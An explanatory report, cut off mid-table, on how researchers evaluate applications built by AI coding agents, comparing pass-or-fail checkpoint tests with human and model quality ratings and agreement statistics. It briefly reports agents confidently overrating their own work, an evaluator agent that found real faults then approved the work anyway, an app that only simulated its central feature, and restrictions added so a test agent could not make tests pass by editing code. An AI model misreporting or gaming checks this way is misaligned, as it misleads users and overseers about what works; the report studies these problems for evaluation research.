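# Checkpoint tests and quality ratings for software written by AI agents

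## What a checkpoint test is and how it differs from a quality rating

A checkpoint test is a pass-or-fail test of one thing that a piece of software should do. The tester puts the software into a known state, does something to it, and compares what happens with an expected result written beforehand. Researchers now run suites of these tests on applications that AI systems have built from a written request. The main alternative is a quality rating, in which a person or a model looks over the application and gives an overall verdict, either as a score or as a choice between two versions.

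Coding agents build these applications. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises software in a loop, using tools such as a terminal and a web browser. A harness, the program around the model, supplies the tools and sets the instructions and limits. The user supplies the specification, a written request for what the application must do.

### What the agent delivers

In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) gave each agent up to five hours in an isolated computing environment to build an application. Each agent returned its code, a configuration file that starts the application's parts together, and the state of its database. One specification, about a page long, describes Zeeter, a social network where members post short texts, follow one another and comment. It leaves almost everything about layout, wording and structure to the agent.

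People with no engineering training can now order software this way, but they have trouble verifying what they get (*WebTestBench*, 2026). Specialists have trouble too, because such a request has no single right answer. Two agents can build Zeeter with different screens, button labels and underlying code, and both can be right. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put this difficulty at the centre of their work on web pages in *WebDevJudge*.

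Ordinary software tests don't work unchanged when agents have that freedom. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, asked agents to rebuild 50 published Python projects from requirements documents. Each project came with its developers' own tests, but those tests call particular parts of the code by name, and an agent may organise the code differently. The researchers therefore needed a second agent to adapt the tests to each new program. Tran and colleagues restricted the freedom somewhat by specifying the programming framework and the database system, because otherwise the applications varied too much to evaluate consistently.

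Most evaluators avoid the problem by testing a program's external behaviour. Tran and colleagues judge only what a user can see and do in a browser. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) specifies what a program must accept and return, and leaves its internal design to the agent.

### Checkpoints, ratings and other uses of the word

From here on, a checkpoint is one specific test of a generated application, with an action or condition and an expected result. All the checkpoints for one application make up its checkpoint suite. Published names for a checkpoint include "test case", "requirement", "substep" and "leaf node".

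Quality ratings come in several forms. In *WebGameBench* (2026), an automated evaluator plays each generated browser game and labels it excellent, usable or unusable. Li and colleagues had models score web pages on five-point scales and also pick the better of two pages. A rating can cover problems that nobody thought to list, such as a tiresome layout, while a checkpoint covers only what is written in it. However, a failed checkpoint shows the developer what to repair.

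"Checkpoint" has several other meanings in the same literature. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, use it for a point in a scripted journey through a website where their program takes a snapshot of the page. Audit tools examine the snapshot afterwards, so nothing passes or fails at the checkpoint itself. For Peng, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *StatePortal*, a checkpoint is a saved program state, which lets a tester start at a late stage of a game, for example, without playing through to it. Similarly, Anthropic's *file checkpointing* backs up files before a coding agent edits them so that the user can go back. In machine learning generally, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, from which engineers can resume, as in AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI*.

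Orlanski and colleagues use "checkpoint" in another sense, to mean a stage at which the request grows. For example, a code-search tool must first handle Python, then two more languages, and so on. They report that the best agent passed 14.8% of checkpoints, meaning that it passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. A reader who mistook each checkpoint for a single test would greatly underestimate the agent.

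*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses "checkpoint" in the sense closest to the one used here. It sets agents to work in a simulated software firm and splits each office task into checkpoints, which are milestones that earn points. Those checkpoints test how the agent carries out a task, while the ones in this report test the finished application.

### A shopping list with ten checkpoints

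In an invented example, a user asks an agent: "Make me a shopping-list web page. I want to add items with a quantity, change the quantity, tick things off, delete them, and find the list as I left it when I come back." The agent builds the page, and a tester tests it against ten checkpoints.

Five concern functional completeness, or how many of the requested features are present and work. Three concern accessibility, or how well people with disabilities can use the page. The last two concern control behaviour, or how buttons, fields, keys and drags respond to use, including how the page rejects invalid actions. This grouping is for convenience, and published suites use different ones.

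| No. | Kind | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional | Add an item with a quantity | Pass |
| 2 | Functional | Change an item's quantity | Pass |
| 3 | Functional | Tick an item off | Pass |
| 4 | Functional | Delete an item | Pass |
| 5 | Functional | Keep the list when the page reloads | Pass |
| 6 | Accessibility | Give every field a name that a screen reader can announce | Fail |
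| 7 | Accessibility | Show ordinary-sized text at a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 | Fail |
| 8 | Accessibility | Allow adding, ticking and deleting by keyboard alone | Pass |
| 9 | Control | Refuse a blank item | Pass |
| 10 | Control | Add one item, not two, on a quick double click | Pass |

The requirements are only headings. A tester needs the full form, which for one checkpoint of each kind looks like this:

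| No. | Starting state | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The list holds milk, quantity 2, and bread, ticked off | Reload the page | Milk still has quantity 2 and bread is still ticked off |
| 6 | The page is open with an empty list | Read the name that the browser passes to a screen reader for each field | Every field has a name that describes what to enter |
| 9 | The list holds only milk, and the item field is empty | Press "Add" | The list still holds only milk, and a message asks for an item |

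The page passes 5 of 5 functional checkpoints, 1 of 3 for accessibility and 2 of 2 for control behaviour. Huq and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had agents build 30 versions of a meal planner that includes a shopping list. All 30 had text with too little contrast and faults in the names or roles that controls present to assistive software, but only two broke the rule on keyboard use. Across the study's three projects, 80 of 90 sites had a perfect score for function.

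A sighted tester might well rate this page four out of five, while a blind shopper who lands in a form field with no name might rate it one.

### Where judgement enters a checkpoint

Once somebody has written a checkpoint, running it can be quite mechanical. It takes judgement to choose the requirement, word the expected result, decide whether the application met it, and weight the checkpoint against the others.

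The choice of requirements can determine the result before anyone opens the application. Tran and colleagues allow a test only if the feature appears in the specification or a qualified engineer would see it as clearly following from the specification. Readable contrast may not clearly follow from a request for a shopping list. The three accessibility checkpoints come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the usual standard for such tests, rather than from the request. Huq and colleagues include them because the law now requires accessible websites in many cases and because users seldom know to ask for accessibility. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) leaves accessibility out as a "subjective" dimension, along with user experience and visual style. The label fits some aspects of accessibility but seems wrong for a contrast ratio,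 which a program can compute. Without the accessibility checkpoints, the shopping list would score 7 out of 7.

Whoever writes the expected result must know what correct behaviour is, and software testers call the difficulty of determining this the oracle problem. *FlowCheck* (2026) explains that test generators such as EvoSuite and TestPilot take the expected result from what the program currently does, so a silent fault can become the expected result. If the shopping list lost its ticks on reloading, a test generated this way might pass only if the ticks disappeared.

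Human authors overreach in a different way, by writing tests that require one particular design. Zeeter's specification limits posts to 280 characters. The matching test enters 281 characters and requires the application to block the post and show a message that the text is too long. The specification never mentions a message, so a text box that stops accepting characters at 280 would meet the specification but, on a literal reading, fail the test. One failed step is enough, because the test has six steps and passes only if at least 90% of them succeed. The flaw remained even though two product managers reviewed every test in the benchmark and a model then audited the tests against the specifications. Checkpoint 9 has the same flaw, because a page can refuse blank items without showing a message by greying out "Add" until the user types something.

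Deciding whether the result occurred is easy when a program compares two numbers and much harder when a person or model has to interpret a screen. Li and colleagues describe a page that was supposed to have a star rating for the category "Demonstration", but the agent had named the category "Presentation". The instructions said to accept an equivalent feature under different wording. Human evaluators did so, while a language model and a browser-operating agent both marked the requirement as unmet. Zeng and colleagues try to reduce this kind of error by asking a model three times whether each requirement is "implemented" or "not implemented", and accepting the answer only if all three match. This filters out inconsistent answers but can't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

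Weighting is the easiest to overlook. Xu and colleagues make an explicit judgement when they give each checkpoint points according to its significance for the whole task. Counting all ten shopping-list checkpoints equally is also a judgement. It gives an unlabelled field the same weight as a double-click fault, even though the missing label may prevent some people from using the page and the extra item added by the double-click takes a second to delete.

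A rater makes all these choices too, but all at once and usually without recording them. A checkpoint test sets out each requirement, its wording and its weight in writing before testing begins, so anyone can dispute them individually.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it, or having a second evaluator make it, gives the same result. It is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, write that agreement between two raters is often called reliability, and agreement between a rater and an established correct answer is called validity.

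Checklists help mainly with reliability. Li and colleagues asked two experts to compare 100 pairs of web pages and say which was better or whether they were tied. The experts gave the same answer 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 92% on 50 pairs for which the researchers had written a tree of binary tests. Most of the gain came from ties. When ties were excluded, agreement was 91.3% without the tests and 95.5% with them. The experts could already tell a better page from a worse one, and the checklist mostly helped them decide when a difference was big enough to count. But two people using the same checklist would agree just as often if it left out something important, because neither would be checking for it.

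*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the fullest treatment of validity. It defines construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to represent. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any evidence of it. Construct validity includes several narrower kinds. Face validity is whether the test looks right at first sight, and content validity is whether it covers all the important parts of the subject. Criterion validity is whether the results agree with other measures of the same thing, and ecological validity is whether the test resembles real use. The shopping-list suite looks reasonable at first sight, but its content validity is weaker because no checkpoint tests the page on a phone, which is where most people would want a shopping list.

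Tests that check a program only from the outside always leave some qualities unmeasured. Tran and colleagues state that they did not measure visual design, readable code or security. A score for visible behaviour is also no evidence of how complexity is distributed in the code, which Orlanski and colleagues measured separately from the tests. They found that in 77% of runs, complexity built up in a few overgrown functions as agents extended their own programs.

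### Agreement, correlation and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. Tran and colleagues had people carry out test steps by hand on 18 applications, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of the steps they had in common. So even trained people with written pass-or-fail steps disagree on roughly one step in ten.

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, can be used to compare scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Across 16 models, Tran and colleagues found r = 0.72 between how often a model used the browser while building and how well its applications scored. A high correlation does not imply agreement. If one evaluator gives three applications 90, 70 and 50 and another gives them 60, 40 and 20, r is exactly 1 even though they never give the same score. With a pass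 mark of 50, they would disagree about whether the second application passes.

Cohen's kappa corrects percentage agreement for the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator says "pass". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Below are three of Shankar and Bangdiwala's cases, recast as two testers, A and B, each judging 100 checkpoints.

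| Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

The bottom row has the highest agreement and the lowest kappa. Each tester passes 95 checkpoints and reports five faults, but no fault appears on both lists, so the testers agree on 90% of checkpoints. Two people handing out passes at random at the same rate would both say "pass" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both say "fail" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5% of checkpoints.

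Correcting for chance agreement matters when nearly every case passes. In the study by Huq and colleagues, two student testers agreed on 118 of 129 functional test cases, or 91.5%. If each had passed 95% of the cases, which is plausible given how well the sites did on function, kappa would be only about 0.1.

Kappa also has critics, because a high pass rate alone can make it fall sharply, even when the evaluators are accurate. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this effect begins to show once one verdict accounts for more than 60% of cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which is 0.895 for the bottom row. It avoids this problem but hides the fact that the testers found no fault in common. For software, it is more informative to report agreement on passes and on failures separately, a remedy that Shankar and Bangdiwala credit to Cicchetti and Feinstein. The share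 of the two testers' "fail" verdicts that the other tester matched is 86% in the top row, 40% in the middle row and zero in the bottom row.

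## Studies that rate generated applications

When researchers first had language models build whole programs, they rated the results because testing them looked impractical. *ChatDev* (Qian et al., 2023) argued that nobody could realistically write test cases for so many kinds of software, especially software with complex interfaces or constant user input. Ratings now take four main forms: people score an application on a numerical scale, people fill in a user-experience questionnaire about it, a model critiques it, or users choose between two applications built from the same request.

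### Early scales and scores

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) presented MetaGPT, a system in which copies of a language model play roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. They wrote 70 software tasks, including small games and data visualisations, and picked seven at random to compare MetaGPT with other systems. People rated the "executability" of each program as 1 (does not work), 2 (runs but imperfect), 3 (nearly perfect) or 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75, and ChatDev, which also assigns roles to models, averaged 2.25.

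They also counted how many times a person had to correct the code by hand, with each correction covering up to three lines. MetaGPT's programs needed 0.83 corrections on average and ChatDev's needed 2.5. This count is arguably more informative than a rating like "nearly perfect," which depends on the rater, because a second person could at least repeat the count.

Qian and colleagues calculated ChatDev's scores rather than asking raters for them. Completeness is the share of programs that contain no placeholder code, and executability is the share that compile and run. Consistency measures how close the code is in meaning to the request, by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that a model produces to represent each text). Quality is the product of the three. ChatDev's quality score was 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.80, or about 0.395, and MetaGPT's was 0.152.

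These scores can be calculated without anyone using the program, so a shopping list app whose delete button doesn't work could count as complete and executable. The formula also multiplies averages, so you can't tell from it how many programs were both complete and able to run. With 56% complete and 88% running, the share that were both could be anywhere from 44% to 56%.

The ChatDev and MetaGPT teams each found their own system better. In the ChatDev study, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, against 41% of MetaGPT's. Both teams reported "executability", but they used different tasks and measured it differently. The MetaGPT team used a score given by people, while the ChatDev team used the percentage of programs that ran. Qian and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 choose between pairs of programs. People preferred ChatDev to MetaGPT in 88% of comparisons, and GPT-4 did so in 57%.

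These measures are still in use. *UA-ChatDev* (2026) reports a quality score of 0.649 for a new version of ChatDev running on Qwen 2.5, against 0.395 for the original. Its figures for the original appear to be copied from the 2023 paper, since they match even the average running time of 148.2148 seconds. ChatDev ran on GPT-3.5 in that paper, so some of the gain may come from the change of model. *TraceDev* (2026) uses three experienced developers to rate executability, arguing that automated metrics cannot fully reflect whether code runs and meets its requirements.

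### A questionnaire with 20 participants

*Empowering Agile-Based Generative Software Development through Human-AI Teamwork* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from people closer to ordinary users. It evaluates AgileGen, a system that expands a short request into scenarios with acceptance criteria before writing any code. The researchers paid 20 participants $20 each. Eleven were students, and the others worked in fields such as design, finance and education. Eight had only basic computer skills.

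After a training session with two practice applications, each participant received three projects. Each project came in several versions, built by different methods and labeled only by number. Participants scored executability from 0 to 3 and filled in the User Experience Questionnaire, which has 26 items scored from −3 to 3. The items combine into six scales: attractiveness, perspicuity (how easy the product is to understand), efficiency, dependability, stimulation and novelty.

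AgileGen averaged 1.26 across the questionnaire, and only its novelty score was below 1. It received the top executability score for 20 of 40 projects, while the 2024 version of ChatDev received it for one.

Hiding the names of the methods was good practice, and because one person rated all the versions of a project, the comparison between methods is reasonably fair. However, the 20 participants each rated three of the 60 projects, so no project had a second rater, and it is impossible to calculate how far raters would have agreed. A low score for one project might reflect a poor application or a strict participant.

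One of the 60 projects, NewsMeter, was supposed to assess the credibility of news articles and explain its scores with evidence. AgileGen produced a page that only simulates this analysis, the application's central feature. Every AgileGen application in NewsMeter's set of 20 projects scored 2 or 3, so a participant gave this one at least a 2, which means that the code runs and mostly meets the requirements. A checkpoint that submitted one sound article and one fabricated article could have revealed that the analysis was simulated.

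### Model critics and the intraclass correlation

A model can rate far more applications than 20 people can. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, used one as a critic in a study where coding agents rebuilt 480 open-source projects from deliberately vague requests. The agents could put up to 16 questions to a simulated client. Tests of the finished program's inputs and outputs were the main measure of success. The critic then read the generated code alongside the original, without running either, and gave three scores:

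- semantic similarity, or how far the new code does what the original does
- API similarity, or how closely the functions and names that other programs would use match the original's
- design quality, or how well the code is organised, regardless of the original

To check the critic, they drew 200 generated projects at random from the output of all the models they tested. Three graduate annotators independently scored every project from 0 to 100 on each measure, using the critic's definitions. The correlations in the first column compare the critic with the average of the three annotators.

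| Measure | Pearson's r, critic and people | Average gap in points | Intraclass correlation: consistency | Intraclass correlation: absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 0.372 | 15.01 | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| API similarity | 0.381 | 12.26 | 0.320 | 0.269 |
| Design quality | 0.471 | 17.83 | 0.367 | 0.221 |

The critic's scores followed the average human score only loosely and typically differed from it by 12 to 18 points. Peng and colleagues call the agreement "positive but moderate" and treat the critic's scores as a supplement to the tests.

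The last two columns, which they describe as inter-rater figures, suggest that the people were not a firm standard either. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. Variation here has three sources: differences between projects (P), differences in how strict the annotators are in general (S), and everything else (E), including disagreements about particular projects. There are two versions of the statistic:

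consistency = P / (P + E)

absolute agreement = P / (P + S + E)

Suppose one annotator gives three projects 40, 50 and 60, and another gives them 60, 70 and 80. Both see the same differences between the projects, so consistency is 1. But the second annotator always scores 20 points higher, which lowers absolute agreement to 0.33.

For design quality, an absolute agreement of 0.221 means only about 22% of the variation in individual scores came from the projects. The gap between the two versions of the agreement measure implies that another 40% came from differences in how strict the annotators were, which leaves 38% for everything else. For semantic similarity, the two versions are almost identical, so differences in strictness hardly mattered, and the annotators instead disagreed about which projects behaved like the originals.

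A single annotator's score is therefore an unreliable measure of a project. An average of several annotators' scores is more reliable. For design quality, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a three-annotator average at 3 × 0.367 / (1 + 2 × 0.367), or about 0.63. A perfect critic's expected correlation with that average would be the square root of the reliability, or about 0.80. For semantic similarity it would be about 0.70. The critic's actual correlations of 0.47 and 0.37 are well below these limits, so noise in the human scores explains only part of why they are weak.

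The critic's scores also diverged from the test results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest semantic score of six models but came fifth on the tests, passing 22% of cases compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. This casts some doubt on the semantic score, which should reflect what the code does. Design scores have more reason to diverge from test results, since working code can be badly organised. When Peng and colleagues gave one agent ready-to-run example tests for 50 smaller projects, its pass rate rose from 37% to 62% but its design score fell from 43 to 39.

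Running a model judge twice won't reveal errors of this kind. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several evaluators on 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a test of agents that serve simulated customers. A model judge gave the same verdict twice on 98% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56%, so either the judge or the benchmark was wrong on the other 44%.

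### Anthropic's separate evaluator

Models can also overrate their own work. In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of building websites and applications with its model, Claude. Agents asked to evaluate what they had made tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The engineer therefore had a second agent do the evaluation. This agent was also too generous at first, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the first agent critical of its own work.

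The evaluator judged websites on four criteria. Design quality meant that colours, typography, layout and images formed a coherent whole. Originality meant evidence of deliberate choices, and a page lost credit for stock components and clichés such as purple gradients over white cards. Craft covered technical execution, including spacing and contrast. Functionality covered whether users could understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing. The engineer gave design quality and originality more weight because Claude already did well on the other two.

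The evaluator used each page in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique. The first agent then revised the page or started again. This went on for 5 to 15 rounds. When the engineer moved on to whole applications, the two agents also agreed on testable criteria before each stage. A level editor for a game maker had 27 criteria. The evaluator was therefore combining ratings with something close to a checkpoint suite.

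An engineering report like this is good evidence that a problem exists and that a remedy can work at least once. It also includes details that a table of results would leave out. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Even after several rounds of tuning, the evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features.

The report can't establish how common these problems are or how much a separate evaluator helps. Its main comparison is between one game maker built by a single agent and one built by the full system. Game characters didn't respond to input in the single agent's version, while the full system's version was playable. But the full system cost more than 20 times as much and included a planning agent, so the evaluator may account for only part of the difference.

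The engineer compared the evaluator's verdicts with their own and changed its instructions whenever the two differed. The eventual agreement between them shows that an evaluator can be tuned to match one person's taste, and another designer might have tuned it to prefer different pages. The match was still imperfect, because the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. The criteria also influenced the designs directly, since including the phrase "museum quality" pushed them towards a similar look.

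### Votes between two applications

When many people vote, ratings don't depend on one person's taste. Arena, an organisation that ranks AI models by public vote, opened WebDev Arena in December 2024. A user enters a request such as "Build a simple chess game", two models each build a web application, and the user tries both and votes for the better one. Users can also declare a tie or say that both are bad.

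Its successor, Code Arena, opened in November 2025 and lets models create and edit files over many steps, as coding agents do. Arena asks voters to consider functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste, but they make a single choice that covers all of these. Arena started a new leaderboard without the old votes because they were cast under different conditions. Even a change to the voting page can alter how people vote, so Arena checks for such effects before changing the page.

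Similar sites differ in which votes they count. Hugging Face's *BigCodeArena* describes about 14,000 conversations, from which the organisers kept 4,731 votes. They counted a vote only if the conversation had at least two turns and its code had run. SWE-Agent-Arena hides the names of two coding agents while they work on the same task in identical environments.

To turn votes into a ranking, these sites use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other. On the Elo scale familiar from chess, the formula is:

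P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400, A should win 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%, of votes that have a winner. A computer finds the set of scores that makes the observed votes most probable. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if the models were never paired with each other, as long as both were paired with some of the same other models.

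WebDev Arena gives each model a single score, but which model is better can depend on the type of application. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the worst models at building games and did much better in other categories. A model's overall rank therefore depends partly on what people happen to request. Many voters clicked on the sample requests on the main screen. Removing duplicates cut the number of votes from 103,096 to 61,473, but only a few models swapped places.

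The scores are also purely relative, so a model could lead the table even if most of its applications were broken, as long as other models' applications were worse. In WebDev Arena, 26% of votes were ties, and 18% of all votes were for "both bad", often because the code failed to compile or relied on a missing library. When Arena calculated win rates by category, it counted a tie as half a win for each side, so a tie between two broken applications had the same effect as a tie between two excellent ones.

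An important advantage of voting over scoring is that it largely removes the effect of differences in strictness, since a strict voter and a lenient one can both prefer the same application. Those differences accounted for about 40% of the variation in ICAE-Bench's design scores. Their smaller effect on votes helps explain why Li and colleagues' experts, ties aside, usually agreed on the better web page even without a checklist.

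### Disagreement over individual requirements

Another possible remedy is to split the rating into small yes-or-no questions. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this with DevAI, a set of 55 tasks in which an agent builds a small AI program. A typical task is to train a model that recognises emotions in speech and save its accuracy in a named file. Together, the tasks have 365 requirements, which the researchers tried to make explicit, binary and easy to evaluate. They listed vaguer wishes, such as "robust" noise reduction, separately as 125 optional preferences.

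Three experts from the research team judged the output of three agent systems, including MetaGPT. They discussed basic standards beforehand but received few other instructions. The first round took about 58 hours of work. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements.

The experts' own descriptions of how they worked explain much of their disagreement. One ran code where possible, and if a requirement failed only because an earlier one had failed, judged it as if the earlier one had been met. Another only read the code and took each requirement literally, but was lenient where the wording was vague. The same program could therefore pass or fail depending on who judged it, even when everyone understood the requirement.

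The experts then spent a combined 28.5 more hours debating the disputed cases until they reached a consensus. Their initial individual judgments matched this consensus on 76% to 93% of requirements, depending on the expert and the system. A simple majority vote matched it on 94% to 95%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the same three people produced both the vote and the consensus.

Zhuge and colleagues also tested models as judges. A judge that could find and open the relevant files matched the consensus on 84% to 90% of requirements. A simpler judge matched it on 84% for MetaGPT but on only 60% and 65% for the other two systems. Its 84% for MetaGPT is only six points above what a judge would have scored by always answering "no", because MetaGPT met just 22% of the requirements.

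Splitting a rating into items doesn't remove disagreement. It may reduce it, but the DevAI study doesn't show whether it does, because the experts gave no overall quality ratings for comparison. Instructions about how to test also seem to matter. Tran and colleagues' reviewers, who followed written steps, disagreed roughly as rarely as the pairs of DevAI experts who agreed most. DevAI's requirements specify what a program should contain but not how a judge should check for it.

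### Qualities that checkpoints tend to omit

Ratings capture some qualities that are hard to test with a checkpoint. One participant in the questionnaire study tried an application for practising sports shooting and said it felt more like a tool for recording training than a game. The application let users choose a sport, set a distance and get an accuracy report, so it could have passed a checkpoint for each of those features without being fun.

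Visual coherence depends on the whole page, but checkpoints usually test one part at a time. In the game maker that Anthropic's single agent built, fixed-height panels left most of the window empty, though each panel could have worked perfectly on its own. Originality is even harder to test, because test writers can't describe a good idea that nobody has had yet.

Checkpoint tests also have a less obvious omission, which is ease of use. Both versions of the game maker expected users to create characters and objects before filling a level, but neither made this clear, and the engineer had to work it out by trial and error. A checkpoint would normally list the steps in the right order, so a tester following it would not run into this problem. The questionnaire's perspicuity scale measures this kind of difficulty.

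Raters can also give credit for features that nobody requested. A participant in the same study had asked for a page that picks students at random to answer questions in class. The generated page included a list for excluding absent students, which the participant hadn't thought of and was pleased to find. A test suite based on the original request would have given no points for that list.

Parts of these qualities can still become checkpoints. Anthropic's "craft" criterion includes contrast, which is already a checkpoint for the shopping list, and a tester could time how long newcomers take to fill their first level. For the rest, comparing two applications is probably the most dependable way to collect opinions. But a comparison doesn't show whether either application is good enough to release. Deciding that requires an absolute standard, which people may apply more or less strictly, as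 the ICAE-Bench annotators did.

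## Scripted tests of features and controls

A scripted test is a short program that operates an application and compares the outcome with an expected result. It takes little effort to repeat, and unlike raters, it doesn't become stricter or more lenient from one application to the next. But it can only follow fixed instructions. A script for checkpoint 9 of the shopping list has to find the item field, leave it blank, press "Add" and read the list. One agent's button may say "Add" and another's may show a plus sign. A third page may have no button and add the item when the user presses Enter. The author has to write the script before seeing any of these pages.

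In *The Agents on Rails Files*, Dementyev and Turner (2026) describe facing this problem when they designed tests for a benchmark of agents that work with Rails, a framework for building web applications. In the first two stages, the instructions fixed enough of the code's structure for ordinary tests to work. In the third, some agents build a whole application from product-level instructions, so the tests have to operate it from the outside, through a browser or web requests.

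A script that tests an application from the outside still needs a way to find the parts it tests. Evaluators can rewrite the tests for each application, require agreed names for its controls, or have the agent build an interface for the tests. They can also write the steps in plain language for a model to carry out, but then the test depends on the model's judgement again. These options differ in how much design freedom they leave the agent and how much they reveal to it about the tests.

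### Rewriting the tests for each application

Zeng and colleagues leave the design entirely to the coding agent, which never sees the original project's tests. A separate test-migration agent, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then adapts those tests to the new program. Technical restrictions stop this second agent from editing the program, since it could otherwise make a test pass by repairing the code. The researchers wanted to avoid giving the coding agent the tests or a skeleton of the code in advance, as benchmarks such as Commit0 do, because a real customer supplies neither.

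The programs passed 93% of the tests written by the agents that developed them, but only 60% of the migrated tests. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that migration uncovers hidden defects, and it probably does. But a migrated test can also fail because the test-migration agent misunderstood the program or the original test, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish these failures from those caused by defects.

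Migration may also lose tests. The original projects average about 120 tests each, but only about 25 migrated tests ran on each generated program. Two programs built from the same document are tested with different suites, so their pass rates aren't strictly comparable.

For these reasons, it makes sense that Zeng and colleagues use the pass rate only as a supplement. Their main measure is a model's judgment of each requirement, based on the test results and the code. On 546 requirements from ten projects, the model agreed with each of three graduate students 76% to 84% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 78% to 88% of the time. This approach doesn't restrict the agent or give it hints, but the evaluation relies on a model both to rewrite the tests and to judge the requirements.

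### Agreed names for controls

Each control on a web page can have a test ID, a name in the code that users never see. *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses these IDs, built from 46 open-source web projects such as calculators and small games. GPT-4o assigned an ID to each important control, and the requirements and test scripts use the same IDs. Each of the 703 tests has "given", "when" and "then" parts, which correspond to a checkpoint's starting state, action and expected result.

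For the shopping list, the request might specify the ID "item-input" for the field and "add-button" for the button. The agent could still put the button anywhere and write anything on it, but a page that adds items on Enter, without a button, would no longer be acceptable. The IDs also work as hints. An ID such as "clear-ticked" reveals that the page needs a control for removing ticked items, which the user may never have thought to request. The requirements are also detailed, averaging 64 words each, with about five per project.

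A missing ID can produce the same test result as a missing feature. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, the best combination, Claude Haiku 4.5 in a system called GPT-Engineer, fully met 54% of the requirements. MetaGPT running on GPT-4o met none, although other systems using the same model met 43% to 51%. Yet raters in a study by MetaGPT's developers had scored its programs close to flawless on average. It may be that nothing worked this time, but the scripts would also produce a score near zero if the features worked and MetaGPT had lost the IDs while passing the request from one of its roles to the next.

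A script can rely on more than IDs if the agent has to follow a finished design. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a picture of every page, the page's structure, and a description containing test IDs. People had marked 8,487 controls in the designs and recorded where each one belonged and what it should do. The evaluator finds a control in the finished application by its position and type as well as any available ID. This makes the search more robust, but the agent has almost no freedom in visual design.

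The evaluator scores each control's placement and behaviour separately. On web applications, 13 of 14 systems scored lower on behaviour than on placement. In an audit covering 12 of the systems, 90% of the web applications had at least one control that produced no detectable response, a fault that a rater could not have noticed from screenshots alone.

After a script clicks a control, it has to check whether the click worked. For links between pages, an obvious method is to check whether the web address changed. Guo and colleagues compared this method with the judgements of people who saw screenshots from before and after interactions with 24 controls. The two agreed only 50% of the time, with a kappa of −0.20. Many applications replace a page's content without changing its address, and some change the address but show a fallback page. When the script checked the content instead, agreement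 rose to 88% and kappa to 0.68. The sample is small, but the address method performed so poorly that a larger sample would probably not show it to be reliable.

Tests can also identify controls by names already in the interface. *ProgramDistill* (2026) describes a system that records actions in a web application and replays them on later builds. The system identifies each control by what a browser can observe, such as its accessibility role, label, placeholder or visible text. If the description doesn't match exactly one element, the system does nothing, which is safer than clicking the wrong button.

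This requires nothing extra from the agent and reveals nothing about the tests. However, it suits new builds of one application better than applications that different agents designed separately, where one button is labeled "Add" and another shows a plus sign. It also makes functional tests depend on accessibility. The shopping list's unnamed field fails checkpoint 6, and if it also has no placeholder or test ID, a script of this kind can't find it to run checkpoint 1. The page would then fail a functional checkpoint even though a sighted user can easily add items.

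### A test interface inside the application

Names are of little use for many games, because a browser game often draws its whole picture on a single surface, with no separate buttons or labels for a script to find. The situation to be tested may also arise only after ten minutes of skilful play. *GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the agent to build a test interface into each game. The benchmark has 47 games from 12 genres, 32 two-dimensional and 15 three-dimensional, and the agent delivers each one as a single web page.

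For every game, the agent receives a prompt, a description of the gameplay and a specification of the interface. The interface consists of four methods, which are commands that a test script can call:

| Method | What it does | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| `reset` | Returns the game to its initial state | It must clear temporary effects |
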